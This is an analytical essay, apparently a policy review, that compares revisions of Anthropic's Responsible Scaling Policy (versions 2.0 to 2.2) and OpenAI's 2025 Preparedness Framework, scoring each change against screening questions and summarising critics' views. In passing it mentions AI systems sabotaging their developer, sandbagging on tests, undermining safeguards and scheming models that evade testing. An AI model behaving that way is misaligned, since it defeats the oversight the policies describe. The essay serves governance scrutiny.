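Version 2.0 also changes what happens when a released model turns out to need ASL-3 safeguards. Under version 1.0, Anthropic had to stop offering the model to new customers while it assessed the risk. Under version 2.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer may approve interim measures that give the same level of assurance. The LessWrong defender considered this slightly worse than the old rule because the interim measures could last indefinitely. The change gets a "yes" on the safeguard and bindingness questions.

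### Who decides and who hears about it

The board still approves changes to the policy. Version 2.0 adds only that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose them, so this clause gets seven "no" answers to the screening questions. Version 2.0 does shift power over evaluations. The board previously approved them in advance, but now the two executives decide whether a Capability Report is convincing and send it to the board and the Trust before deployment.

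Under version 1.0, the Responsible Scaling Officer had to report to both the board and the Trust every quarter, noting any failures to carry out the policy. In version 2.0, Anthropic promised regular updates on non-compliance only to the board, so the Trust lost a source of information. This change is flagged under the authority question.

A footnote in version 2.0 also allows Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without similar protections and so poses a serious risk to the world. Version 1.0 allowed looser rules only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. In that version, Anthropic also refused to treat other companies' dangerous models as an excuse for its own. Under the new footnote, the company must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation, but need not consult anyone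 in government first. The change gets a "yes" on the bindingness and authority questions.

Some of the new procedures are stricter. Anthropic committed to having an outside party review, about once a year, whether it had followed the policy's procedures. It also promised a channel for reporting violations anonymously, which version 1.0 had required only as part of reaching ASL-3.

### The four shortfalls

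Anthropic reported these failures from the policy's first year:

- Its latest tests finished three days after the three-month deadline. The company said that staff had used the time to improve their elicitation. The six-month interval permits such a delay.
- Staff replaced the five placeholder autonomy tasks without updating the policy. Anthropic called the old rule ambiguous on whether they needed to, and thought the new tasks were a better test. Version 2.0 contains no list of tasks, so staff may now change them freely.
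- Some tests left out basic techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting, which makes a model reason step by step, and best-of-N, which takes the best of several answers. Version 2.0 does not permit this, because testers must allow for expert prompting and any serious attacker would know these methods. Anthropic's remedy was to start tracking such gaps.
- In one subject area, staff had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer. Version 2.0 has no such buffer to establish.

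Three of the four failures would therefore be allowed under the new rules. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk, but no outside reviewer had confirmed this.

Anthropic said it lengthened the interval because rushed tests are worse. The three-day delay is weak support for this, since a one-week grace period would have covered it without doubling the interval. The missing techniques are better evidence, because hurried teams are likely to skip steps. But Anthropic also said there was little risk that these tests had seriously underestimated its models, which is less convincing the more the rush harmed the tests.

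The answer to the timing question is "yes" for the four changes that match these failures and "cannot tell" for rules that apply only at ASL-3. All of Anthropic's models were at ASL-2, and the company had not published how close its next model was to ASL-3. In September 2023 Anthropic had expected the ASL-3 rules to become relevant "in the next year or two", and a year had already passed.

### Scores

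The table lists every change described above. If a question does not appear in a row, the answer was "no". For four changes, the only verdict is Anthropic's own. They are on the reference list because Anthropic's changelog presents them as relaxed or removed requirements, and the list also includes the company's objection that they did not make the policy less safe.

| Change from 1.0 to 2.0 | "Yes" | "Cannot tell" | Verdict |
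|---|---|---|---|
| Full tests every six months, not three | Detection, timing | | Listed by Anthropic, disputed |
| Informal forecasts replace the sixfold buffer | Detection, bindingness, timing | | Listed by Anthropic, disputed |
| Autonomy threshold becomes a checkpoint | Threshold, coverage, bindingness | Timing | Listed by SaferAI and the LessWrong critic |
| Reports to executives replace set tasks and pass marks | Threshold, authority, timing | | Listed by SaferAI and the LessWrong critic |
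| Elicitation matches realistic attackers, with no 1% figure | Threshold, timing | Detection | Listed by Anthropic, disputed |
| ASL-3 safeguards lose their specifics | Safeguard, bindingness | Timing | Listed by SaferAI |
| ASL-2 defence against distillation removed | Safeguard | | Listed by Anthropic, disputed |
| Interim measures may stand in for ASL-3 | Safeguard, bindingness | Timing | Listed by the LessWrong defender |
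| ASL-4 definition due before deployment, not further training | Detection | Timing | Unjudged |
| Cyberattacks move to ongoing assessment | Threshold, coverage | Timing | Unjudged |
| Weapons threshold covers help to people with basic training | Threshold | Timing | False alarm |
| Trust no longer receives the quarterly report | Authority | | Unjudged |
| Safeguards may fall if a rival lacks them | Authority, bindingness | | Unjudged |
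| Executives propose policy changes, board still approves | | | No flag |

The questions flagged all eight listed changes and raised one false alarm. The timing question flagged four of the eight: the changes to the interval, the buffer, the tasks and the elicitation standard. Other questions had already flagged these four as needing a justification, but only the timing question showed that Anthropic had already fallen short of the old rule in each case.

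## Anthropic's versions 2.1 and 2.2, spring 2025

Anthropic revised its policy twice in the spring of 2025, and described both revisions as minor on its page of updates. Version 2.1 took effect on 31 March and changed several passages. Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May and changed one footnote, about which thieves the ASL-3 security measures had to stop. Eight days later, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, its first model to need those measures.

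### New thresholds in version 2.1

Version 2.0 had one threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) renamed it CBRN-3 and added a higher one, CBRN-4, for models that would substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. A model reaches CBRN-4 if it can raise a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team.

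The new CBRN-4 threshold is an improvement, but it is incomplete. Anthropic only "expected" that it would require ASL-4 safeguards, and had not yet written down what those were. It did promise to describe the safeguards for every threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it.

Version 2.1 also split the threshold for AI research and development (AI R&D) into two, each with its own requirements. AI R&D-4 covers full automation of entry-level research, and AI R&D-5 covers dramatic acceleration of AI development.

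| Ability | Security under 2.0 | Security under 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automating entry-level research | At least ASL-3, higher standard expected | ASL-3 |
| Dramatically accelerating AI development | At least ASL-3, higher standard expected "especially" here | At least ASL-4 |

The minimum security requirement for automating entry-level research was ASL-3 in both versions, but the split removed a forecast that more would be needed. In version 2.0, Anthropic expected either ability to require security strong enough to stop state-level thieves, and planned to settle the details once a model could do a wide range of two-to-eight-hour software tasks. Version 2.1 settled on ASL-3 for AI R&D-4 and no longer mentioned a higher standard for that threshold.

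The answer to the safeguard question is "no" here because the question covers only protections that the old text required. The answer to the bindingness question is also "no", since Anthropic had treated the sixfold buffer as a requirement but never its forecast. Under this strict reading, none of the seven questions captures what version 2.1 took away from someone who had read version 2.0 as a sign of stronger security to come.

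The split also brought two improvements. The minimum security level for dramatic acceleration rose from ASL-3 to ASL-4. For AI R&D-4, Anthropic now promised a written case identifying the main risks from a model that pursues goals its developers did not intend, and explaining how the company had reduced them. In version 2.0, it had only expected to need such a case.

### The promise to prepare the next level's tests

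Anthropic had originally promised to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. Version 2.0 relaxed that deadline, and the company dropped the promise in the changelog for version 2.1. It considered the promise needlessly complex because dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups. Instead, it would re-examine its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

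The detection question flags this change. Anthropic had promised to have tests for the next danger ready before a model came near it. Under the new rule, it looks for missing thresholds while upgrading the safeguards for a model whose old ones are no longer adequate. It must still check that model against the higher thresholds before deploying it, but it has less time to prepare.

Lovely (2025), in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, criticised Anthropic for launching Claude Opus 4 without keeping its original 2023 promise. An Anthropic spokesperson told him that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that the October 2024 revision had changed how safety levels worked. The company later added that its current policy did define thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely accepted this but noted that the 2023 promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", the concrete tests that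 show a model is approaching a threshold.

Both sides are right about part of the promise. The CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5 thresholds for ASL-4 were in place seven weeks before Claude Opus 4 launched. But a threshold only describes a dangerous ability, and outsiders could not see which test result would have led Anthropic to conclude that the model had reached one.

Anthropic's changelog left out a related deletion. In version 2.0, the company had promised to update its list of thresholds when a model reached the checkpoint of two-to-eight-hour tasks. That update would have been the occasion to decide whether self-replication needed its own threshold. Version 2.1 still requires tests for "any additional risks" at the checkpoint, but not an update to the list. The seven questions cover tests, thresholds and protections, but not promises to reconsider the rules at a set time, so none of them identifies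 the deletion. The number of tests stays the same, no safeguard changes, and both versions name self-replication as an ability that may deserve attention.

### The insider footnote

ASL-3 security must make Anthropic "highly protected" against most attempts to steal model weights. The policy's list of potential thieves includes criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) changed the footnote to the word "employees", which limits who counts in that group.

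In version 2.1, Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In version 2.2, it promised controls against "basic insider risk" and excluded "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders". The exclusion therefore grew from insiders who were both highly sophisticated and state-compromised to insiders who were either sophisticated or state-compromised.

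The new footnote also defines "sophisticated" by access, although the word suggests skill. A sophisticated insider is anyone who has persistent access to "systems that process model weights", or who can request temporary access to them. A basic insider has neither persistent nor temporary access. An employee who could request access but has not done so fits both definitions. Under another footnote in the policy, the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer decides what ambiguous passages mean.

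The table applies the two versions to five possible thefts.

| Thief | Version 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Employee with no access to the weight systems, acting alone | In scope | In scope |
| Researcher with persistent access who wants to sell the weights | In scope | Out of scope |
| Engineer who requests a few hours' access in order to copy the weights | In scope | Out of scope |
| Criminal gang that steals the login of an employee with access | In scope | Unclear |
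| Highly skilled foreign agent on the staff | Out of scope | Out of scope |

Excluding state-compromised insiders changed the policy less than it seems to, because the main text already excluded state programmes that target Anthropic specifically and gave "insider compromise" as an example of how they might do so. The larger change concerns employees who have access and act for their own reasons.

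"Out of scope" means that Anthropic can meet the standard without being able to stop such a theft, though it may still try. In its non-binding plans of October 2024, Anthropic intended to replace persistent high-level access to the weights with temporary access that a colleague must approve each time. Those controls would make theft harder for the employees that the new footnote excludes. But after 14 May, the company could drop or weaken them and still claim to meet ASL-3 security.

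### The launch of Claude Opus 4

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards, calling this a "precautionary and provisional" step. The company could no longer rule out that the model had reached CBRN-3, which was enough to require the safeguards, though it had not established that the model had done so. According to Lovely, Jared Kaplan told *TIME* that in internal tests the model was better than earlier models at advising novices on how to make biological weapons. Anthropic ruled out a need for ASL-4.

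If a model needs ASL-3 security and Anthropic cannot provide it, Anthropic must take interim measures that give the same assurance, such as moving the weights to an isolated network. If it cannot do that either, it must delete the weights. It must also pause the training of any model at least as capable. The date of the footnote matters because, if Anthropic had fallen short only on insiders with access, these rules would have applied under version 2.1 but not under version 2.2.

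### The dispute over the change

Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog. For CBRN-3, it was worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which it thought was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a prompt that defeats a model's refusals on almost any topic) than from theft of the weights. It thought the "relatively small number" of employees able to steal them did not change the risk much. For AI R&D-4, it was worried that an AI system might sabotage the company from within, which generally does not depend on theft.

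On 23 May 2025, the day after the launch, Greenblatt objected in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (2024), a page of short posts he began that year. He did not accept that the change was minor, because Anthropic had not explained what counted as a system that processes weights or how many employees could get access to one. If everyone who worked with the weights other than through a tightly restricted interface counted as having access, that could be a large share of the technical staff. He also doubted that a company could be highly protected against criminal gangs without being protected against its own insiders, since gangs typically break in by hacking an insider and using that person's access.

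Greenblatt partly sympathized with Anthropic's argument about biological weapons, though he thought rivals might steal a valuable model for other reasons and that it could then spread. He found the argument about AI research much weaker, because a less careful company could use a stolen model to speed up its own work. He guessed that a model at AI R&D-4 would make AI research about 1.5 times as fast, and that Anthropic might not need ASL-4 security until a model made it about five times as fast. ASL-3 security would have to suffice for models between those two levels.

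This second criticism is the stronger one, and the policy supports it. Of the two ASL-3 standards, Anthropic requires only the security standard at AI R&D-4, and that standard's purpose is to prevent theft. If theft mattered little at that threshold, there would be little reason to require the standard. Screening each revision only against the one before it also misses the combined effect of the two spring revisions. In version 2.0, Anthropic expected to need more than ASL-3 security for a model that could automate entry-level research. Version 2.1 dropped that expectation, and version 2.2 then reduced what ASL-3 security covered.

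Greenblatt also suspected that Anthropic had been breaking its own rule before it changed the footnote. He asked why the company would have lowered the standard if its security already met it. But he acknowledged that Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that cost too much to keep, or might have decided only after 14 May that the model needed ASL-3. He thought that a short period of weaker security for this model was not "that big of a deal", and that other companies had made worse security commitments. His main complaint was that outsiders could not check.

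Owen Cotton-Barratt, replying to the post, defended late changes in principle. He argued that a company understands a risk better as it approaches, so it may honestly conclude that a lower standard is enough. He conceded that a biased company would behave the same way and that outsiders would struggle to tell the two apart. Greenblatt answered that people need time to comment on a policy before it applies. Cotton-Barratt was fairly sympathetic to this and suggested a fixed period for public comment, even a short one. Anthropic's policy required new versions to be published before they took effect but set no minimum notice period.

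Lovely considered the footnote a more significant retreat than the missing ASL-4 tests. Anthropic's published replies to him were about those tests and the procedure for amending the policy, so its main defence of the footnote is still the changelog.

### Scores

For the footnote, the answer to the safeguard question is yes, because Anthropic narrowed a required protection. The answer to the bindingness question is also yes, because the exception to that requirement now covers more people. The answer to the coverage question is no, because the policy still treats theft of the model weights as a danger.

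The answer to the timing question is "cannot tell" because, on 14 May, Anthropic had not announced that a model needed ASL-3 safeguards. The launch eight days later made the timing look much more suspicious but does not change the score. Anthropic's own staff could probably have answered the question on 14 May.

The table leaves out the improvements.

| Change | "Yes" | "Cannot tell" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
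| 2.1: No higher security standard expected for automating entry-level research | | | No flag |
| 2.1: Next level's tests no longer promised in advance | Detection | Timing | Listed by Anthropic and Lovely, disputed |
| 2.1: No update to the threshold list at the autonomy checkpoint | | Timing | No flag |
| 2.2: ASL-3 security no longer covers insiders with access | Safeguard, bindingness | Timing | Listed by Greenblatt and Lovely, disputed |

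### Screening by length

A simpler method would be to review only revisions that changed more than 100 words of the policy, not counting the changelog. Reviewers would have examined version 2.1, because it added several hundred words of thresholds, definitions and rules, most of them improvements. Version 2.2 expanded the footnote from 43 words to 94, so they would not have reviewed it even if they had counted every word of the new note.

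Lowering the limit would not solve the problem. Of the 51 extra words, 49 come from the two definitions, which made the exclusion clearer. The sentence that sets out the exclusion became two words shorter. If Anthropic had changed only that sentence, the edit would have been tiny, and readers could not have known that "sophisticated" referred to access.

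## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025

OpenAI replaced its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) with version 2, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), on 15 April 2025, shortly before it released its o3 model. The 2023 framework rated four kinds of danger on a four-level scale and allowed a release only if the risk remaining after safeguards was Medium or lower. Version 2 changes the list of dangers, the scale, the tests and the release rule, so the two texts are hard to match clause by clause.

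OpenAI said it rewrote the framework partly because its models had so far been too weak to cause severe harm, even without safeguards, but it expected them to be strong enough "soon". Newer models that reason step by step were also improving without large training runs, so OpenAI was releasing models more often and wanted tests that could keep up.

The word "soon" affects the timing question. If OpenAI's models were about to reach the High level in biology or cyberattacks, the company would soon have to meet its own rules for that level. The answer to the timing question is therefore "yes" for every change to those rules.

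### The list of dangers

The 2023 framework tracked cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. It also had a place for "unknown unknowns", dangers that nobody had yet identified. Version 2 has three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tests for these and has set thresholds for them. A danger must meet five criteria to be on this list:

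- **Plausible:** there is a believable path from the model's ability to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for the harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could be as large as that definition.
- **Net new:** nobody could do the same thing, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
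- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy exists.

OpenAI may classify a danger that fails a criterion as a Research Category, which it studies without setting High and Critical levels. The five Research Categories are long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests), autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons.

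Under the second criterion, a danger that is easy to measure gets more protection than an equally large one that nobody knows how to measure. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, proposed that OpenAI track the latter kind anyway, rely on judgement where tests are lacking, and treat a suspected High level as High.

Persuasion is in neither list. In 2023, OpenAI defined High persuasion as the influence of a "country-wide change agent", and Critical as the ability to convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. Version 2 leaves persuasion to OpenAI's usage rules, which restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and to its misuse investigations. These measures mostly apply after a release, whereas the 2023 framework required tests before it.

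OpenAI says persuasion does not fit the criteria, but does not specify which one it fails. Measurability is an unlikely reason, since the company had already rated its o1 model Medium for persuasion. Mowshowitz concluded that only the fifth criterion could explain the decision, and objected that persuasion might be irremediable in practice, because people a model had persuaded would not want to undo the result. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) quoted several other critics, including Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, who called the change a mistake given the growing persuasive power of language models.

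An unnamed safety researcher told Goldman and Kahn that usage rules were a reasonable way to handle persuasion, partly because it is hard to test before release. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman also thought removing the persuasion category was right, but he was somewhat worried about models that deceive or manipulate. That concern is relevant because the 2023 category included tests for deception and social engineering. Parts of those subjects remain on the research list, under long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards. OpenAI later brought harmful manipulation back in a separate document.

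The removal raises a flag on both the coverage and threshold questions. The answer to the timing question is "cannot tell", because a published rating of Medium does not show how close o1 or its successors were to High.

OpenAI split the old autonomy category in three. Self-improvement stayed on the tracked list, while long-range autonomy and autonomous replication moved to the research list because OpenAI thought their threat models were not mature enough. Under the 2023 framework, a model that could survive and copy itself in the outside world with little human instruction was rated Critical, and OpenAI could not develop it further without mitigations. The new framework gives such a model no level unless it also crosses a threshold for another capability. Mowshowitz strongly disliked this change, citing new research suggesting that models were close to replicating themselves.

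He accepted moving nuclear and radiological weapons to the research list because he considered biological weapons by far the largest of the four CBRN dangers. OpenAI argued that it could not study nuclear weapons fully without classified information. The coverage and threshold questions also flag this change, but this is a false alarm.

Mowshowitz and Stein-Perlman disagreed about the removal of the "unknown unknowns" category. Mowshowitz thought the category was meant to prepare for dangers before anyone could name them, and that revising the framework once they became known was no substitute. Stein-Perlman welcomed the removal because he thought the category had never made sense and that OpenAI had ignored it.

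### Matching the old levels to the new

The 2023 framework rated how dangerous each model was without safeguards (the pre-mitigation score) and with them (the post-mitigation score), both on a scale of Low, Medium, High and Critical. OpenAI could release a model only if its post-mitigation score was Medium or lower.

Version 2 has a single score, for capability, and keeps only the High and Critical levels. OpenAI may release a model rated High once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI had loosened its limit, from "medium risk" to a willingness to release "high risk" models. Whether the change loosened the limit depends on which old score the new one replaces.

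If "High" in version 2 means the same as "High" after safeguards in 2023, the limit on release has risen from Medium to High, so the answer to the threshold question is "yes". The answer to the safeguard question is "no", because the 2023 rule banned the release of such a model and so set no safeguards for releasing it.

If "High" in version 2 matches "High" before safeguards in version 1, both texts require protection before release at the same level, so the answer to the threshold question is "no". The safeguard question is harder to answer. The old standard was a defined level, Medium. In biology, for example, a safeguarded model at Medium could help experts make a known weapon but could not enable people with basic training to make one. The new standard is that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" risk, which might turn out stricter or weaker than Medium, so the answer is "cannot tell".

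| How the levels match | Threshold question | Safeguard question |
|---|---|---|
| New High = old High after safeguards | Yes | No |
| New High = old High before safeguards | No | Cannot tell |

The second match is better because OpenAI now rates a model by testing a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests, which is close to what the old pre-mitigation score measured. Mowshowitz reached a similar view. He called the new rule "a rather large retreat on the commitments", but then decided it was "not a functional change", because under both versions OpenAI responds to a High model by adding safeguards until the risk is acceptable.

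Three examples show where the outcomes differ.

| Model | 2023 rule | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology: High without safeguards, Medium with them | Release allowed | Release allowed if OpenAI finds the safeguards sufficient |
| Biology: High without safeguards, still High with them | No release | Probably no release, but no scale defines "sufficient" |
| AI research: High with or without safeguards | No release | Release allowed once security meets the High standard |

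The loss of Medium matters because of the second model. OpenAI said it removed Low and Medium because they "were not operationally involved" in its work. That is true only in the sense that no model had yet needed to come down from High. On paper, safeguards had to bring a model down to Medium. Stein-Perlman complained that sufficiently minimizing the risk would be the right goal for any dangerous model, so it hardly amounts to a standard. OpenAI also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient.

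The old standard was also flawed, though, because OpenAI measured risk after safeguards by rerunning the same tests on the protected model. As Stein-Perlman pointed out, a model that refuses plain requests will do well on such tests even if a jailbreak would get past its refusals. OpenAI, which also called the old method flawed, now tests each safeguard separately. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an article on the research group FAR.AI's website, argues for testing models both with and without their safeguards, and credits OpenAI with reporting both for o1. The detection question flags the end of the repeat tests, but this is a false alarm because Stein-Perlman approved of the change.

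The loss is clearer for the third model. For High ability in AI research, version 2 specifies only security controls as safeguards. Mowshowitz read this to mean that OpenAI would let the public use a model just short of a "superhuman AI researcher" as long as the weights were secure. The answer to the safeguard question is "yes" here.

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argued in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that by dropping the Medium level, OpenAI encourages the release of models with Medium abilities, such as o1, which it had already released. But the 2023 rule already allowed those releases, so the criticism applies to both versions.

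### Thresholds that moved

Several definitions changed along with the scale. In 2023, a model reached Critical autonomy if it could do AI research entirely on its own, for example by finding a way to double the efficiency of computation. Under Version 2, a model must be a "superhuman research-scientist agent" or, as a backstop, must speed up research enough that OpenAI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

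OpenAI's example of that pace is four weeks per generation, which implies that a generation took about twenty weeks in 2024. After three months at the faster pace, OpenAI would have built roughly three generations, or more than a year of progress at the 2024 rate. Mowshowitz made a similar calculation and concluded that by the time this test confirmed the danger, it would be far too late to respond. The threshold question flags this change.

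It also flags two edits that analysts did not mind. The old High level for weapons included a model that helped an expert develop a new threat. Version 2 keeps only help to novices at High and moves help to experts to Critical, where the new threat must also be highly dangerous, so a model that helped an expert create a less dangerous new threat would no longer reach any level. Mowshowitz still considered the biological and chemical thresholds stronger overall. The High level for cyberattacks now refers to removing "existing bottlenecks", which is vaguer than the old wording about working attacks on well-protected targets. He found the cyber thresholds essentially unchanged.

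### Fine-tuned models

Testers can fine-tune a model for a harmful purpose, for instance on virology data, to find out how capable an attacker could make it. In 2023, OpenAI promised to run its tests on versions fine-tuned for each kind of misuse. Version 2 calls for testing a model that rarely refuses, at its strongest settings and with the best available tools. It mentions fine-tuning only as an example of what testers should do if OpenAI plans to release the weights.

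Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed the change at once and wrote on X that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was "overall happy" to see the framework updated. The new rule makes sense for attackers who can only send messages to a model, because they cannot retrain it. But a thief who steals the weights can retrain it, and the same framework requires stronger security at the High capability threshold because of the risk of theft.

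Before the revision, Adler praised OpenAI in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* as the only company to have promised such tests, but found limited evidence that it was running them. According to a press report that Goldbach (2025) reposted on his blog three days before version 2 came out, OpenAI had fine-tuned only an older and weaker model, and had never published such results for o1 or o3-mini. OpenAI might have run tests that it did not publish. Even so, o3 was about to come out and the old promise would have covered it, so the answer to the timing question is "yes". The detection and bindingness questions also flag the change.

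The narrower promise did lead to tests later. In October, METR (2025) published a review of OpenAI's work on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. OpenAI had fine-tuned the model for harmful purposes to see whether it could reach the High capability threshold in biology and chemistry or in cyberattacks. METR made 17 recommendations, all of which had to be feasible within 14 business days.

### When testing starts

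The 2023 framework required tests before, during and after training, as often as needed to catch any significant change in ability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled. A training run that ended with ten times the effective compute of the last tested model would therefore need at least three rounds of tests, as it passed two, four and eight times that model's compute.

Under version 2, OpenAI tests a new or updated deployment if it could plausibly reach a threshold that an existing Safeguards Report does not cover. It tests a model during training only if its forecasts suggest a severe risk at that stage. A fine-tuned, distilled or compressed version of a model below the High threshold ordinarily needs no further safety measures, unless OpenAI has reason to believe that the new version's abilities have grown significantly.

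OpenAI's point about reasoning models is a fair argument against relying on compute alone, but a weaker one for dropping the trigger, because the old rule already required tests after any significant gain, whatever its cause. None of the critics discussed this change, but the detection question flags it.

Version 2 divides tests into automated "scalable evaluations" and slower "deep dives" by experts. If a model stays below preset levels on the automated tests, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude without deep dives that it is not at High. Mowshowitz thought it very unwise to rely on automated tests alone near a threshold. Stein-Perlman wanted a safety buffer, since OpenAI treats test results as a lower bound on a model's capabilities. The 2023 text had no numerical buffer either, so this does not count as a change under the screening questions.

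### Who reviews and decides

The main decision-making chain is the same in both versions. The Safety Advisory Group advises OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone he designates. The board can reverse a decision, and the leadership may act without the group. Coggins and colleagues made this power one of their main findings, but, as Mowshowitz noted, it was already in the 2023 text. The answer to all seven questions is no.

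The 2023 framework required OpenAI's Preparedness team to send a monthly report, with forecasts of how the risks would develop, to the Safety Advisory Group, the leadership and the board. Version 2 dropped this report, and Stein-Perlman thought the old framework was better on forecasting. The detection question flags the loss of early warning, and the authority question flags the loss of the report to the board.

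The old text also entitled the board to documents "without needing to proactively ask", and let staff see reports and decisions, with some redactions. Under the new text, a board committee has "visibility into processes" and may demand more, while employees may request a summary. OpenAI's leadership still appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group, but no longer has to consult the board on appointments. Both changes are flagged under the authority question, and nobody appears to have written about either.

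OpenAI promised in 2023 that independent outsiders would audit its test results. Under version 2, it will work with outside testers if it thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available. Stein-Perlman called this "weaker but more honest", because he believed OpenAI had ignored the old promise. The answer to the bindingness question is "yes". The answer to the timing question is "cannot tell", because the old text let the Safety Advisory Group set the audit schedule, so outsiders could not know whether an audit was overdue.

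OpenAI also replaced its yearly safety drills, in which staff were to rehearse emergencies, with continuous attempts to break its safeguards. This change raises a flag under the safeguard question.

### The clause on rivals

Version 2 allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities "without comparable safeguards". In its announcement, the company put it this way: "we may adjust our requirements". It must meet these conditions:

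- OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that the rival has done this.
- It judges that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

The 2023 framework had no such exception, so the answer to the bindingness question is "yes". The answer to the timing question is also "yes", because OpenAI expected to need its High safeguards soon.

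Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Goldman and Kahn that the clause foreshadowed a race to the bottom. Mowshowitz, however, thought it reasonable to reconsider a precaution once a rival's release had made it less useful, and he liked the duty to acknowledge the change publicly. Stein-Perlman thought the clause might make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards were inadequate, but he did not trust the company to stay ahead of its rival.

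The last condition is weaker than it looks because it depends on the rival's protections. If a careless company releases a High model with almost none, OpenAI could remain "more protective" with very little. Only the condition on overall risk would then constrain OpenAI, which makes that assessment itself. Mowshowitz also worried that two companies might each accuse the other of recklessness. He wanted a trusted outsider to check that OpenAI's protections included everything the rival had and more.

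### Improvements

Stein-Perlman's overall verdict was mixed, but he thought version 2 was clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together. He gave it most credit for addressing the company's internal use of misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. If a model reaches High in cyberattacks, OpenAI must have safeguards against misalignment before it uses the model internally on a large scale.

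The 2023 text's only sentence on the subject required "dependable evidence" that a Critical model would not start extremely dangerous tasks by itself. The safeguard question flags the removal of that sentence, but Stein-Perlman considered the new section much better, so the flag is a false alarm. He still doubted some of the evidence OpenAI proposed to accept, because a scheming model could misbehave so rarely that no test would catch it. Mowshowitz asked why only cyberattacks clearly triggered these safeguards, when a misaligned model could also be dangerous in biology or AI research.

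The new Safeguards Reports are another improvement. For each release that needs one, staff must set out how severe harm could happen, which safeguards address each route to harm, how well they work and how much risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group reads it alongside a Capabilities Report on the model's test results.

OpenAI also extended testing to powerful AI agents that it uses only internally, and to old models released under new conditions, such as with fine-tuning enabled. It promised to publish test results for major releases and to review the framework at least once a year. The Critical level for cyberattacks became easier to reach, since a model now has to find and exploit serious flaws in "many" critical systems instead of "all software projects". OpenAI applied the new wording to Astra in 2026, shortly after announcing another rewrite of the framework.

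### What OpenAI's summary left out

OpenAI summarised the revision in its announcement and in a change log at the end of the framework. The change log is more complete. It lists the end of the safety drills and of the repeat tests on protected models, both of which the announcement omits, and makes clear that nuclear and radiological weapons are no longer a tracked category. Even so, Mowshowitz warned his readers not to rely on the change log.

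His warning was justified, because neither summary mentions these changes:

- the narrower promise to test fine-tuned models, which the change log covers only as "more detail" on testing methods
- the end of the test at each doubling of effective compute
- the loss of the monthly reports, the promised audits, and the board's right to consultation and automatic documents
- the removal of "unknown unknowns"
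- the higher Critical level for AI research, and the lack of any safeguard except security at High
- the redefined High levels for weapons and cyberattacks, and the deleted sentence on alignment

### Scores

| Change from the 2023 framework to version 2 | "Yes" | "Cannot tell" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion removed | Threshold, coverage | Timing | Listed by Mowshowitz and Etzioni, disputed |
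| Autonomy and self-replication become research topics | Threshold, coverage | | Listed by Mowshowitz, disputed |
| "Unknown unknowns" removed | Coverage | Timing | Listed by Mowshowitz, disputed |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons become a research topic | Threshold, coverage | Timing | False alarm |
| "Medium or below" gives way to sufficient safeguards at High | Timing | Safeguard | Listed by Mowshowitz, who doubted its effect |
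| High ability in AI research needs only security | Safeguard | Timing | Listed by Mowshowitz |
| Critical level for AI research rises | Threshold | | Listed by Mowshowitz |
| High level for weapons covers only help to novices | Threshold, timing | | False alarm |
| High level for cyberattacks reworded | Threshold, timing | | False alarm |
| Fine-tuned tests only if the weights will be public | Detection, bindingness, timing | | Listed by Adler |
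| No test at each doubling of effective compute | Detection | Timing | Unjudged |
| No repeat tests on the protected model | Detection | | False alarm |
| Monthly reports and forecasts end | Detection, authority | Timing | Listed by Stein-Perlman |
| Outside audits become discretionary | Bindingness | Authority, timing | Listed by Stein-Perlman |
| Yearly safety drills end | Safeguard | Timing | Listed by OpenAI, disputed |
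| Board not consulted on Safety Advisory Group members | Authority | Timing | Unjudged |
| Board and staff no longer receive documents by default | Authority | Timing | Unjudged |
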